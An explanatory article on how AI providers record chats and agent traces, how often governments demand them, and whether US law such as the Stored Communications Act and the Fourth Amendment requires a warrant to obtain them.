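# Government compelled access to AI inference logs and what it means for user trust

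## What does an AI provider record, and who can demand it?

Most people who use an AI system use a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers and which they reach over a network through an app, a website or another firm's software. The company (the provider) usually records this use in an inference log (inference means running a trained model). The log can hold prompts, answers, uploaded files, times, and account and network data. A state can order the provider to hand the log over, much as it can order a bank or a telephone company to hand over its records. Disclosure under such an order is called compelled access, as distinct from disclosure the provider chooses to make from the same log.

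People tell chatbots things they would tell few other people. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the privacy terms of five consumer chatbots and described users confiding health symptoms, legal strategies, money worries and moments of acute distress. Chatbot providers have no duty comparable to the professional secrecy a doctor or lawyer would owe someone who disclosed the same things. The second part of the study, on governments and courts, slightly overstates the problem in arguing that no legal right protects these conversations, only the provider's retention choices and the user's own habits. OpenAI (2026), in its policy on government data requests, requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives US authorities the text of a chat. But a warrant requirement only affects how hard it is to obtain a record that exists, so it makes sense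 to start with what providers record.

### One request, from phone to disk

Suppose someone opens a chatbot app on a phone and asks about chest pain.

The user's device supplies the first records. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the IP address (the number that identifies a network connection), browser type, date and time of the request, device identifiers and general location. The company already has the user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history from the account. An assistant built into the phone can collect much more. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists call and message logs, contacts, installed apps and screen content, depending on permissions. Google blurs the location before storing it with a chat, to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. But the location data it saves also includes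 the IP address, which an internet service provider can often match to a subscriber.

The question then travels encrypted to the provider's servers. It is decrypted on arrival because an ordinary service needs readable text to run the model. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the network company Cloudflare decrypts requests to OpenAI's US and EU regional addresses inside the region. The model often receives more than the user typed, since the service can add earlier turns of the chat, remembered facts about the user, and files.

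Providers temporarily cache the model's intermediate numbers to avoid repeating work on the same text. OpenAI may hold these in encrypted form on the local machine for up to 24 hours, and they would be of little use to an investigator. A record of the model's reasoning would be more useful. Google includes "model thinking steps" in the data it collects, so the log can contain reasoning about the chest pain that never appeared in the answer.

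A safety classifier, an automated program that scores text for signs of misuse, may also examine the exchange. For its API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, OpenAI by default keeps prompts, responses and classifier outputs in an abuse-monitoring log for up to 30 days. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep a chat that its systems flag for two years and the classification scores for seven. For the last five of those years, Anthropic could still show that a chat was flagged for a particular kind of misuse, but it would no longer have the text needed to judge whether the flag was correct.

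Finally the service saves the chat, so that the user can come back to it. This is the copy people know about.

### Content, non-content and the several copies

Investigators and providers divide these records into content and non-content data. Content includes prompts, outputs and files. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school (Stanford CIS, 2025) quotes OpenAI's definition, "text files or input or output" in using its services. Non-content data covers the account and its use. In its report on government requests for the second half of 2025, OpenAI gives name, email address, payment information and transaction history as examples. The distinction matters because authorities often need a stronger legal instrument to obtain content.

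The distinction between content and metadata comes from older services, and some AI records fit it badly. OpenAI describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content. A self-harm score is metadata in that it contains none of the user's words, but anyone who reads it learns roughly what the conversation was about. Similarly, a remembered fact such as "has a heart condition" discloses what the user said, even though the user may never have typed those words.

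The same conversation can also sit in several places under different rules:

- **Chat history** is the copy the user sees and can delete. Files can escape that deletion. As OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains, a file that the user has saved to the library survives the chat it came from.
- **Saved memory** is a set of facts and preferences that the service draws from past chats to shape later ones. It's much shorter than the history and, for someone who wants to know about a person, probably more convenient. A ChatGPT user must delete it separately. A temporary chat doesn't add to it, but OpenAI lets a personalised temporary chat draw on what is already there.
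- **Abuse-monitoring copies** exist so that the provider can look for misuse. The user doesn't see them in the chat window.
- **Training and review copies** are conversations that the provider uses to improve its models. Google cuts the link to the account before it sends chats to outside reviewers, then keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes everything else.

That broken link makes it hard to meet a demand that starts from a named suspect, because the provider may have no way to look the person up. It protects the user less if the text itself contains a name, an address or a distinctive story.

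### How long the records last

The retention periods below are the defaults on the providers' pages in late 2026. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers its business products and its API.

| Provider | Service | Default period | What can last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, personal plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Separately saved files; de-identified copies; data under security or legal holds |
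| Google | Gemini Apps, personal accounts | 18 months, adjustable; temporary chats 72 hours | Human-reviewed chats, up to 3 years |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max | No fixed limit; up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Flagged chats, 2 years; safety scores, 7 years; feedback, 5 years; de-identified training copies, up to 5 years |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Until deletion or the end of the organisation's chosen period | Data under security or legal holds |
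| Anthropic | Claude for Work and Enterprise | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats, 2 years; safety scores, 7 years; feedback, 5 years |
| OpenAI | API | Up to 30 days for abuse-monitoring logs | Stored conversations, agents and files, until deletion |
| Anthropic | API | Up to 30 days | Flagged content, 2 years; safety scores, 7 years |

The large difference between consumer services is whether anything happens when the user does nothing. A Gemini chat disappears from the user's activity after a year and a half unless the user changes the setting. A ChatGPT chat from three years ago is still there. (Whether pressing delete really puts a conversation out of reach is a harder question than the table suggests.)

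Anthropic's account of how long it keeps API data is not entirely consistent. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company does not retain prompts and outputs by default, except for its most capable models, while its page for organisations says it deletes them within 30 days. Both can be true if 30 days is a maximum that the company rarely reaches. A customer with no special contract should probably assume 30 days.

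Business customers can often negotiate zero data retention, a contractual promise that the provider will not store prompts and outputs once it has returned the response. Even then, Anthropic keeps classifier results, and OpenAI keeps an uploaded image if its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has also required 30 days' retention for its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is for safety, because some attacks are spread over hundreds of slightly different prompts and can be detected only when a classifier compares them. Some organisations have permission to use Fable without retention, but most others must accept retention to use Anthropic's strongest models.

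### What an agent leaves behind

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using outside tools. The record of those steps, called the agent trace, can include tool calls, retrieved documents, screenshots and the model's intermediate text. A trace holds more than a chat log because it includes what the agent found as well as what the user decided to say.

Take a patient who tells an agent to move a cardiology appointment to a day when she is free. The trace might build up like this:

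1. The agent searches her email for the clinic and opens the confirmation. The trace now has the search terms, the message, and whatever else the search returned, which could include a referral letter or a test result.
2. It opens her calendar and reads the next two weeks. That adds the names of people she is meeting, the places, and the reason Tuesday is impossible, say a custody hearing.
3. It goes to the clinic's website, where she signs in, and fills in the form. The trace gains the web address, the page content, screenshots, her date of birth and insurance number, and the cookies that keep her signed in.
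4. It reports the new time. Between the steps it has written notes to itself, and one of them may put the heart condition and the custody hearing in the same sentence.

Google says the records Gemini keeps can include more than what the user types, such as information from connected apps, thinking steps, page content, screen captures and cookies "that contain your website authentication info". OpenAI's design keeps a bit less. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a sign-in form that sends the password straight to the remote browser, so the model doesn't see it and ChatGPT doesn't store it. The session stays signed in for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

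Other companies also hold records of the same errand. The email provider has the mailbox, the calendar host has the altered entry, and the clinic has the new booking. If the agent used a cloud browser, the clinic's web log would normally show the IP address of the AI company's machine instead of the patient's phone. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, a connected app may receive relevant parts of the conversation, existing memories, and the user's IP address and approximate location. The app's maker handles this data under its own terms. OpenAI keeps connected-app data used in a chat until the user deletes that chat, even if the user disconnects the app.

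Before AI agents, an investigator who wanted this information would have had to send separate demands to the email company, the calendar host and the clinic, and would have needed to know which clinic to ask. Each demand had its own legal test, and each recipient might have objected or warned the patient. The AI provider now has extracts from all three, already sorted by purpose, and an investigator can obtain them with one demand.

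The trace contains only what the agent opened, not the whole mailbox. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports on a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a body of companies and civil society groups concerned with government demands. It relays a caution from the technologist Matt O'Shaughnessy that an agent's access to data does not by itself give a government access. The company has to collect the data, retain it, and store it in a way that it can link to a user.

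Providers' retention terms mostly give users less privacy with agents than with chats. OpenAI keeps the stored state of agents on its API until the customer deletes it, and won't apply zero data retention to them. Anthropic does the same with transcripts of the agents it hosts. When an organisation's staff run Claude's coding and office agents on their own machines, Anthropic's compliance system can hold the transcripts for six years by default. Gemini's remote browser only works while the user's activity history is on, so users can't delegate that kind of task and opt out of the record. For *ChatGPT agent*, now withdrawn, OpenAI allowed itself 90 days to purge deleted screenshots, compared with 30 for an ordinary chat.

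A product's design can leave records with the customer rather than the provider. Anthropic's API tools for controlling a browser or a computer run on the customer's side, and the computer tool's screenshots stay there too. An authority that wants those screenshots has to ask the customer, although the text and images that the software sends to the model still pass through Anthropic.

### Four ways out of the provider's hands

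Christakis distinguishes four routes by which a conversation leaves the provider's control.

- **State compulsion:** an authority uses legal force to obtain the record. This is compelled access, the subject here.
- **Proactive referral:** the provider decides on its own to report a user to the authorities, usually because a conversation suggests danger to someone.
- **Civil discovery:** a party to a private lawsuit obtains records as evidence. In December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give twenty million ChatGPT conversations to its opponents in a copyright case, and nearly all of them belonged to people with no part in the dispute. Smaller cases use this route too. OpenAI (2026) has a procedure for civil subpoenas, and may object if the litigant has not first tried to get the chats from the other side.
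- **Breach:** someone steals the data, or the provider exposes it by mistake.

The routes differ in who decides on access and what safeguards apply, but they all depend on the same stored record. If a provider keeps a log for safety monitoring, a prosecutor or divorce lawyer can also seek it, and a thief can try to steal it.

### The legal instruments

Names and tests vary by country. In outline, and with US practice as the model:

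- A **subpoena** is a written demand for records or testimony, which a prosecutor or agency can often issue without a judge's prior approval.
- A **court order** is a judge's command, here to disclose records, on whatever showing the relevant statute requires.
- A **warrant** is a judge's authorisation to search for or seize specified things, on probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.
- A **preservation request** is a demand that a provider keep existing data while the authority obtains an order to disclose it.
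- A **gag order** forbids the provider to tell the user, or anyone, about a demand.

Under OpenAI's policy, in force since 1 January 2026, US authorities can get non-content data with a subpoena, court order or warrant, but content only with a warrant or its equivalent. If OpenAI US receives a valid preservation request, it holds the data for up to 90 days and will extend that by another 90. This gives investigators time to draft the warrant even if the user, who may not know about the request, deletes chats in the meantime. OpenAI notifies the user before it discloses anything unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. If a gag order applies, OpenAI notifies the user after the order expires. The company may also disclose data without any order if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Authorities can request this kind of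 disclosure but can't require it, so it isn't compelled access.

Which company receives the demand depends on the user and the product. OpenAI serves most people through a US company and residents of the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish one. In most cases, it expects foreign authorities to make demands under the relevant country's law. Google divides Gemini users in a similar way. When a business uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon holds the retained data. An employer may also be able to provide an employee's chats, because administrators of a ChatGPT business account may be able to read them.

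OpenAI also asks that a demand identify the user account unambiguously. Most investigations begin with a suspect, so this is usually no obstacle. But with a reverse-prompt warrant, investigators start with a prompt and seek the person who entered it. Stanford CIS asked in 2025 to what extent OpenAI can search for a prompt across accounts, and how far back such a search could go.

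## How often do governments ask for AI conversations?

Governments rarely ask for AI conversations, considering how many people have them, but the number of requests is growing fast. The longest record comes from OpenAI, which publishes counts for each half-year. It received 8 requests for content in the first half of 2024 and 146 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

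In the table, "answered" means OpenAI disclosed some data, which may be less than the authority wanted. Figures for the first half of 2025 are missing, and the newest disclosure figures are for late 2025.

| Period | Content requests | Answered | Accounts disclosed | Non-content requests | Answered | Accounts disclosed | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 8 | 6 (75%) | 11 | 29 | 18 (62%) | 49 | 0 |
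| Jul–Dec 2024 | 13 | 10 (77%) | 17 | 57 | 43 (75%) | 114 | 1 (1 answered) |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 75 | 62 (83%) | 84 | 224 | 146 (65%) | 307 | 10 (1 answered) |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 146 | – | – | 620 | – | – | 28 |

Over two years, content requests grew about 18-fold and non-content requests about 21-fold, so both doubled roughly every five to six months. ChatGPT also gained many users in that time, so requests per user rose more slowly.

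In October 2025, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn predicted in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that requests would multiply once investigators learned that OpenAI could supply useful data. Google had already seen similar growth in geofence warrants, which require it to identify every device near a given place at a given time. After Google began complying with them, they grew to over a quarter of all the US warrants it received.

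OpenAI's figures only partly fit this prediction. Content requests had already risen almost sixfold in the year to late 2025, mostly before the first warrant became public. They roughly doubled in the next half-year, a slightly slower pace. Growth in non-content requests did speed up, from about doubling every half-year to nearly tripling. Publicity may have contributed to the increase, but investigators were already turning to OpenAI before it.

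The numbers are still tiny. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in the second half of that year, or about one account for every ten million users. It also disclosed names, payment details or other non-content data for 307 accounts, some of which may be the same ones. Even with no overlap, the two groups together come to about one account for every two million weekly users. News coverage has sometimes treated the 84 accounts as the total. TechSpot, for instance, wrote that OpenAI disclosed data from "more than 80 accounts".

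The late 2025 figures also show little sign of dragnet requests. The 62 content requests that OpenAI answered covered 84 accounts, an average of 1.4 each. If every request covered at least one account and none overlapped, the broadest could have covered at most 23. OpenAI's summary for early 2026 has no account figures, so the same check isn't possible for the period when requests grew most.

OpenAI doesn't explain why some requests produced no data. The 17% of content requests that went unanswered may include both refusals and requests for which OpenAI had no matching data. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* separates the two. Microsoft rejected 21% of the requests it received about consumer accounts in late 2025 and found no data for another 13%.

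### Other providers

Anthropic receives far fewer requests than OpenAI. It received none in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 2 content requests covering 8 accounts and provided data in response to both. It also received 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts and provided data for 7 of them. That 35% share is much lower than OpenAI's 65%, but with 20 requests, a few unusual cases could account for much of the difference. The account figures aren't comparable because Anthropic counts the accounts that requests covered, while OpenAI counts the accounts whose data it disclosed.

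Anthropic also reports preservation requests, which ask it to retain account data and which OpenAI's tables leave out. It received 7 in late 2025, covering 29 accounts, more than three times as many accounts as the content requests covered. Some of those accounts may appear in content requests in 2026. Anthropic's transparency hub, as updated on 23 July 2026, had figures for banned accounts and child-safety reports in the first half of the year, but its latest report on government requests still covered late 2025.

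Microsoft received 27,412 law enforcement requests about consumer accounts in the second half of 2025, almost ninety times OpenAI's total. That figure covers all its services, including Outlook, OneDrive and Xbox, so outsiders can't tell how many requests concerned Copilot, its AI assistant. About 30% of the requests that OpenAI answered in late 2025 produced content, compared with 8% at Microsoft. This may be because police often go to Microsoft to learn who is behind an email address, and to OpenAI to learn what someone said. The comparison is rough because the two companies offer very different services.

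xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence. Its guidelines for law enforcement, published under the name SpaceXSI, set out how to submit a subpoena, court order or warrant, but give no count of how many arrive. xAI does have a "transparency report" for 2025, but it covers users' own requests under California privacy law, such as the 229,589 times that people downloaded their account data.

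### Two warrants that became public

The first publicly known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data came from a child abuse investigation. Brewster (2025) reported it in Forbes on 20 October, after a court in Maine unsealed it. Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, had spent a year trying to identify the administrator of a child exploitation site on the dark web. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and described specific prompts and some of the answers. Gizmodo noted that the prompts seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes.

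This gave the agency a way to identify an account without knowing whose it was. A chatbot usually words a long answer differently each time, so the text of one can work almost like a fingerprint. The agency put the prompts and answers in its affidavit (the sworn statement supporting the application) and asked OpenAI for information on the person who had entered them. It wanted:

- the names and addresses on any matching account
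- payment data
- details of the person's other ChatGPT conversations.

OpenAI complied by providing an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents aren't public. The government has since arrested a suspect. Abdalla credits the request with helping to solve the case, though it's hard to know how much it contributed without seeing the spreadsheet.

The other conversations are the most intrusive item on the list. The agent already had the prompts that identified the account, and with the warrant could use them to obtain everything else the person had asked.

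In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) considers this warrant properly limited because it sought one user whom the affidavit tied closely to the sites, and the long answers made a false match very unlikely. Broader warrants are more worrying. Pfefferkorn reasons that if OpenAI could find the one account with a particular prompt and answer, it could probably list every account that entered a given prompt. This is only an inference, since OpenAI hasn't described how it ran the search. Whether a court could lawfully order such a list is a separate question.

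The FBI's Grok warrant, obtained in January 2026, was more conventional because the agents already had a suspect and asked for his conversations. According to Court Watch, which reported the case with 404 Media, the FBI was investigating a man accused of harassing and threatening the husband of a woman he knew. The agents received the prompts for about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife. The FBI also says he used Grok to write a complaint about the husband, which someone then filed with the husband's employer.

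The conversations in this case were themselves evidence of the alleged offence, whereas the known prompts in the Homeland Security case were useful only for identifying a person. An investigator can therefore have reason to seek a chat log even when nobody suspects that the user discussed a crime with the chatbot.

The Grok warrant remains under seal, and the public knows about it only because the FBI described it in an affidavit. Without request counts from xAI, the public can't tell how many similar warrants there have been.

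### What the counts miss

US law lets companies report **national security demands** only in ranges. These demands include orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which can obtain content, and national security letters, which can obtain only limited information about a user's identity. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported 0–249 such demands affecting 0–249 accounts. The number of demands could therefore be anywhere from zero to more than three times the 75 ordinary content requests.

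The upper limit is still informative because a few orders can reach many accounts. Microsoft received fewer than 500 FISA orders for content in the first half of 2025, but they affected at least 33,500 accounts, an average of at least 67 per order. OpenAI's range rules out anything on that scale in late 2025. Anthropic uses a narrower range but publishes it a year late. It reported 0–99 demands for both 2023 and 2024, so a rise from none to 99 wouldn't show.

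**Sealed cases.** Secrecy probably distorts the totals less than one might expect. Microsoft, for example, still counts demands that come with gag orders, which made up 32% of its US demands in late 2025. But secrecy keeps the public from seeing what a request covered and whether it was reasonable. A Washington Post review, summarised by TechSpot, found chatbot conversations in only 12 public court cases over two years, and some of those conversations came from phones or civil lawsuits. OpenAI alone answered 62 content requests in six months, so very few disclosures can have surfaced in the cases the review found.

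Police can often get chats from a seized or searched device without going to the provider. A Missouri student accused of damaging 17 cars agreed to let officers search his phone, where they found messages asking ChatGPT how much trouble he was in and whether anyone could tell it was him. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that most people consent to such searches. Cases like this wouldn't appear in an AI company's count of government requests. Police may well get chat evidence from devices more often than from providers, but nobody publishes figures that would show whether they do.

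Anthropic encourages authorities seeking a business customer's data to go directly to the customer where possible. Microsoft also tries to redirect them, and says that well under 1% of the demands it receives concern its larger business customers. It received 190 such demands in late 2025 and had to provide data in 94 cases, including content in 45. If an agency asks an employer directly for a worker's chats, the AI company may never hear about it. If a business uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, a demand to Amazon for the retained data wouldn't necessarily appear in Anthropic's figures.

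The number of requests doesn't show how much data was disclosed. A warrant for one afternoon's chat and a warrant for three years of chats, saved memories and agent traces each count as one content request, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how many conversations it handed over. This omission matters more as people use agents, because each request can cover more information even if the number of requests stays the same.

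Providers also report users to law enforcement on their own initiative. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is more than 65 a month, compared with about 24 content requests a month in the first half of the year. The company gave no referral figure for earlier periods. In one Florida case, OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The FBI passed the information to local police, who found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He later pleaded guilty to charges that included stalking. Police can follow a referral with a warrant for the rest of the account, so referrals and content requests probably overlap.

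US law requires companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI sent the centre 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, more than 850 times the number of government requests it received for content.

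## Do US police need a warrant to read chatbot conversations?

In practice, police usually get a warrant. OpenAI requires one before disclosing the text of a chat, and federal agents obtained one in both the Homeland Security and Grok cases. It's less clear what would happen if a provider accepted less than a warrant. Pfefferkorn points out that in its policy, xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant" but doesn't specify which of these is needed to obtain content.

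Two bodies of law could require a warrant, whatever the provider's policy. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, regulates what information communications companies may disclose. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, which usually means that police need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. The statute is more detailed, but chatbots don't fit its definitions well. The constitutional argument became much stronger in June 2026, but the amendment restrains only the government, so it doesn't stop a company from voluntarily handing over a conversation.

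### The Stored Communications Act

McCutcheon describes the Act as filling gaps in the Wiretap Act, which protects communications in transit, by covering communications that a provider has stored. The Act applies to two kinds of provider, and one company can be both. An **electronic communication service** lets users send or receive electronic communications, as an email service does. A **remote computing service** offers storage or processing to the public over a network, as firms in the 1980s did for businesses without large computers of their own.

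Under Section 2703 of the Stored Communications Act, the government needs a warrant to compel disclosure of content that an electronic communication service has held in "electronic storage" for 180 days or less. For older content, and for content held by a remote computing service, the text of the Act also allows a subpoena or a court order if the government notifies the user, though it can often delay the notice. A subpoena is enough for basic account data such as names, payment details and IP addresses. More detailed non-content records require a court order, and to get one, investigators must give specific facts showing that the records matter to an investigation.

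Section 2702 limits voluntary disclosure. A covered company "shall not knowingly divulge" the contents of a communication to anyone unless an exception applies (quoted in Didwania, 2023). The exceptions include consent, emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury, child abuse reports and orders under section 2703, but not subpoenas from private litigants.

So even if the Act fully covers ChatGPT, its text wouldn't require police to get a warrant for a three-year-old chat. The same is true of old emails, but a court decision discussed below protects them.

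### Does the Act cover chatbots?

Pfefferkorn thinks the Act clearly covers chatbot conversations. For over twenty years, US courts have treated data sent between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though the other party is a computer. They have also treated search queries and web form entries as content, and prompts look much like these. Outputs should also count as content, because the Act defines "contents" as any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication.

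Richard Salgado and Stephanie Pell reach a similar conclusion from the Act's history in a March 2026 paper for Lawfare. In a passage reproduced in a Stanford lecture, they argue that an electronic communication doesn't have to involve a second person. Congress knew in 1986 that customers uploaded data to have it stored or processed for their own use, and a prompt is data sent for processing.

The Act's definition of "contents" may even cover a safety classifier's self-harm score. If it does, investigators would need the same legal process to get the score as to get the chat.

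It is harder to say whether an AI company is a covered *provider*. A business doesn't become a communication service just by receiving electronic communications through its website. In a 2005 case about JetBlue's passenger data, a federal court in New York held that the airline was neither kind of provider. Even if the Act applies, it might give users little protection if a court treats OpenAI as the intended recipient of their messages. The Act allows disclosure with the recipient's consent, so OpenAI could consent to its own disclosure.

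"Remote computing service" seems a better fit, since running a model is processing. But the Act protects content held by such a service only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to access it for other purposes. Many chatbot providers reserve the right to train on chats, which could put those chats outside the Act's protection. In July 2024, a California appeal court used similar reasoning against Snap and Meta, finding that the Act didn't bar them from disclosing content they could use for their own business. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, objected that this upset a decades-old understanding. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the case, so the ruling is better evidence that judges can accept this argument than of what the law is. If the argument did prevail,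 users who had opted out of training might, oddly, have more legal protection than those who hadn't.

Practitioners mostly expect courts to apply the Act. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of privacy lawyers agreed that many chatbots probably fall into both categories, but conceded that a court could decide otherwise because the definitions are outdated. The Homeland Security agent who sought the ChatGPT warrant also cited the Act. Pfefferkorn treats this as a sign of the government's view, but notes that the agent may have reused a template for email warrants.

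On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California gave some support to those who doubt that the Act covers chatbots. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which a ChatGPT user killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months before the shooting without alerting police. It asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep the chat logs under seal, citing the Act as one reason. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She set 8 December for the release of the logs, except for conversations about weapons and explosives and some narrow redactions.

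The dispute was over sealing court records, which the public normally has a right to see. A party that wants secrecy must give compelling reasons, and OpenAI didn't meet that burden. The court wasn't deciding what police need to obtain a chat, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Even a company that the Act plainly covers might lose such a motion, because section 2702 restricts what a provider divulges and barely addresses documents already in a court's files. Still, OpenAI had a strong incentive to show that the Act covers it, and litigants who want chats from AI companies will quote the ruling.

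### If the Act doesn't apply

| | If the Act covers the provider | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Government demands for content | A warrant for recent communications; on the text alone, sometimes less | Whatever the Fourth Amendment requires |
| Government demands for account data | A subpoena for basic data, a court order for more | Usually an ordinary subpoena |
| Volunteering chats to police | Forbidden outside the exceptions | Allowed, unless another law or the company's own promises forbid it |
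| Subpoenas from private litigants | Generally blocked for content | Allowed under ordinary discovery rules |
| Wrongful disclosure | The user can sue under the Act | The user needs another legal claim |
| Preservation requests and gag orders | Available under the Act | The government needs another legal basis |

Without the Act, the most serious loss for users would be its ban on providers voluntarily disclosing their chats. Suppose a detective with no warrant emails a provider to ask for a customer's chats, and the provider sends them. Under the Act, the provider would have broken the law. The Fourth Amendment might not prohibit the disclosure, because it applies to a private company only when the company acts as an instrument of the government, and a company that freely agrees to a request may not qualify. Companies could also report users on their own initiative more freely, since they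 would not have to fit each report into one of the Act's exceptions.

Without the Act, a criminal defendant could subpoena a witness's chats from OpenAI. Didwania argues that the Act's text prevents defendants from subpoenaing content from social media companies, even when it might help their defence, and courts had so far agreed.

Some protections would remain. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. California's own Electronic Communications Privacy Act requires state and local police, but not federal agents, to get a warrant for electronic communications, and it lets courts exclude evidence obtained in breach of it.

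The federal Act has no such exclusion rule, so a defendant who proves a violation can't use the Act to keep the chats out of court. Pell and Salgado propose adding one for certain violations, along with notice to users and a definition of "processing services" suited to modern systems. That definition would probably settle the argument over chatbots.

### From bank records to *Chatrie*

For about fifty years, the main obstacle to constitutional protection has been the **third-party doctrine**, which holds that a person who voluntarily gives information to a business has no reasonable expectation of privacy in it. Police therefore don't conduct a "search" when they get the information from the business. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), and taken literally, it would also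 cover every chatbot prompt.

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with their provider. Investigators had used the Stored Communications Act to get about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails without a warrant, and the court found the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed this. The decision binds federal courts in only four states, but large providers adopted its warrant requirement nationally. The Washington Stand quotes a sponsor of a 2026 reform bill complaining that only this kind of appeals court ruling prevents the government from getting old emails without a warrant.

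In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a week of records showing which cell towers a phone had connected to. These records revealed far more than dialled numbers, and people could hardly avoid creating them.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a geofence warrant to make Google disclose which phones had been within 150 metres of it. One belonged to Okello Chatrie, who had turned on Location History, a Google service that recorded his phone's position about every two minutes. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining his records was a search, even though they covered only two hours. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons.

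### Does *Chatrie* protect chats?

Most of Kagan's reasoning applies easily to chatbot conversations. She compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are stored on Google's servers. A chat history fits that description better than Location History does, since the user wrote half of it and goes back to reread it. The government had also argued that Location History was optional and that only about a third of account holders used it. Kagan replied that nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, takes some deliberate act, and that people don't lose their privacy by doing ordinary things on their phones. On this view, chats keep their protection even though using a chatbot is optional. A single short chat should also get the same protection as years of them, because the Court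 rejected any grace period for small amounts of data.

The weak point is whether a prompt is "shared". Kagan found that Chatrie hadn't truly shared his location, in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it. A chatbot user does want the provider's system to use the prompt. In *Smith*, the Court gave no weight to the fact that the telephone company connected calls automatically, so it may not help that a chatbot user wants an answer from a machine and doesn't expect an employee to read the question. A better argument for the user is that *Smith* concerned only the numbers dialed. The Court had already protected what callers *said*, in *Katz v. United States* (1967), although the telephone company carried their words. But the company didn't take part in the conversation, as OpenAI's model does. Much may depend on whether judges think of a chatbot as a tool, like a word processor,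 or as someone the user has confided in.

Judges have already taken the less protective view in related cases. When Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for twenty million ChatGPT logs in the copyright litigation, he distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose calls had been wiretapped because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, according to The National Law Review. In December 2025, the lead opinion in a Pennsylvania Supreme Court case, *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, applied the third-party doctrine to ordinary Google searches. Both rulings came before *Chatrie*, and Stein's concerned civil discovery, but prompts are similar enough to searches that prosecutors could cite both rulings.

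Justice Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, wrote that Google search history still falls "squarely within the third-party doctrine". The majority didn't respond to this example, and its formal holding covers only location data. TeachPrivacy makes the related criticism that banks and telephones were also indispensable to daily life, so it isn't obvious why *Miller* and *Smith* survive. Before the decision, Pfefferkorn predicted that the losing side would draw fine distinctions, as many lower courts did when they read *Carpenter* narrowly.

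The votes still look favourable for users. Gorsuch rejects the third-party doctrine altogether and treats Location History as Chatrie's property, partly because he could edit, export and delete it. Chatbot users can generally do much of this with their chats, and OpenAI's terms give them ownership of their inputs and outputs. Justice Barrett dissented because Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his *public* movements, and a private question about a medical symptom is at least not public. At the oral argument, the government's lawyer assured the justices that his theory didn't extend to stored emails, photos and documents (Reason, 2026), so the government would now have to explain why a letter drafted in ChatGPT deserves less protection than one drafted in Google Docs.

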